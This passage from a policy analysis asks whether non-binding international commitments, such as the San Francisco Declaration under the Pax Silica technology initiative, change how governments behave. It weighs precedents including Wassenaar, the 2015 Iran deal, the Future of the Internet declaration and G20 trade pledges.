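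The most important difference is that Wassenaar has a list. A Japanese official can copy a Wassenaar entry into a regulation almost word for word, but would have to work alone to turn the San Francisco definition of sensitive technologies into a list.

The declaration could still enter national law indirectly. A British minister who decides whether to block a takeover might cite it as evidence that a technology matters to allies. The State Department could also require companies that receive money from the Pax Silica Fund to follow a security standard from one of the working groups. A company that signed such a contract would have to follow the standard, but the ten governments would not.

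### Evidence that political commitments change conduct

India's behaviour before it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement is good evidence that governments take non-binding rules seriously. In 2017 it added a large new category to its national control list to match Wassenaar's dual-use list, and the members admitted it that December. India had no legal duty to join or to comply, but it changed its law because it wanted membership, which the existing members could grant or refuse.

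The Obama administration described the terms of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as political commitments. Iran nevertheless removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. International inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that it had taken the required steps. Iran had strong reasons to comply, since the agreement was very detailed and the lifting of sanctions depended on the inspectors' report. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, and his administration maintained that the United States had broken no treaty.

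Another 2015 commitment concerned the same danger that the San Francisco signatories describe. Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets through cyberattacks to help its own businesses. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China and found that the number of networks they were breaking into fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. But most of the fall came before the two presidents met, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

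Political commitments can also help people outside government by giving them a text to quote when they criticize it. In Moscow in 1976, dissidents formed a group to record Soviet violations of the Helsinki Final Act, and others did the same elsewhere in Eastern Europe. The Soviet authorities jailed many of them. Historians disagree about how much the groups contributed to the changes of the late 1980s.

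Supporters of non-binding declarations sometimes claim success too early. *What the Declaration on the Protection of Humanitarian Personnel Means* (2025), by GISF, a network of aid organisations concerned with security, states that a non-binding declaration on aid workers carries weight in shaping donors' policies and the practice of states. This was a reasonable prediction, but GISF published it a month after governments launched the declaration, too early to establish whether it had that effect.

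### Evidence that they do not

The 2022 Declaration for the Future of the Internet is probably the closest precedent for the San Francisco Declaration. It was also an American initiative on technology, and it had no legal force either. More than 60 partners joined, including Australia, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to HSToday's *United States and 60 global partners launch declaration*, they were to promote its principles in line with their own laws while respecting each other's freedom to regulate. *Empty Promises?*, a launch-day response from the digital rights group Access Now, supported the principles but called the declaration "nice on paper" and objected that it largely avoided the subject of mass surveillance.

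The signatories, including Senegal, promised among other things not to shut down the internet. In June 2023, during protests over the conviction of an opposition leader, Senegal's government cut mobile internet access in parts of the country. It did so again that summer and the following February. The promise was clear and the breach was easy to see, but the signatories had not agreed on any consequences for breaking it.

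Governments can break economic promises even faster. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, pledged not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By March 2009, the World Bank had found that 17 of the members had introduced measures that restricted trade. Tariffs did not return to the levels of the 1930s, and the pledge may have helped, but the World Trade Organization's binding rules were probably a large part of the reason.

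Political scientists have a more general objection. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments often comply with international agreements because the agreements require little more than the governments would have done anyway. High compliance may show only that a promise was easy to keep. This objection applies to treaties too, but it is an obvious worry about a declaration that a government can satisfy by recognising the importance of something.

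Pax Silica's history gives the sceptics some support. Four days before the founding declaration, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets the decision as part of a "moving gap" strategy, in which the United States concentrates on staying ahead at the frontier and lets its companies sell to wider markets. The administration did not reverse the decision after the signing, and no partner is known to have called it a breach. The promise to protect sensitive technologies evidently left Washington free to decide for itself whether a powerful AI chip was too sensitive to sell.

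In the political commitments that worked best, governments specified what each side had to do, somebody could check whether they did it, and a government that failed stood to lose something it wanted. Iran's agreement had all three features until 2018, and India's change to its control list had most of them. The Future of the Internet declaration had a clear promise but no penalty. The San Francisco Declaration currently has even less, because most of its promises are too general to check.

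ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* likewise calls the goals of the initiative as a whole sound but insufficient on their own. The further steps would not have to include a treaty. For example, the ten governments could agree to tell each other within 30 days whenever they refuse a licence for an advanced chip. Partners could then see who was complying, and a government that kept missing the deadline could lose access to the others' reports. Even if non-binding, such a promise would be harder to ignore than anything they are known to have signed in San Francisco.
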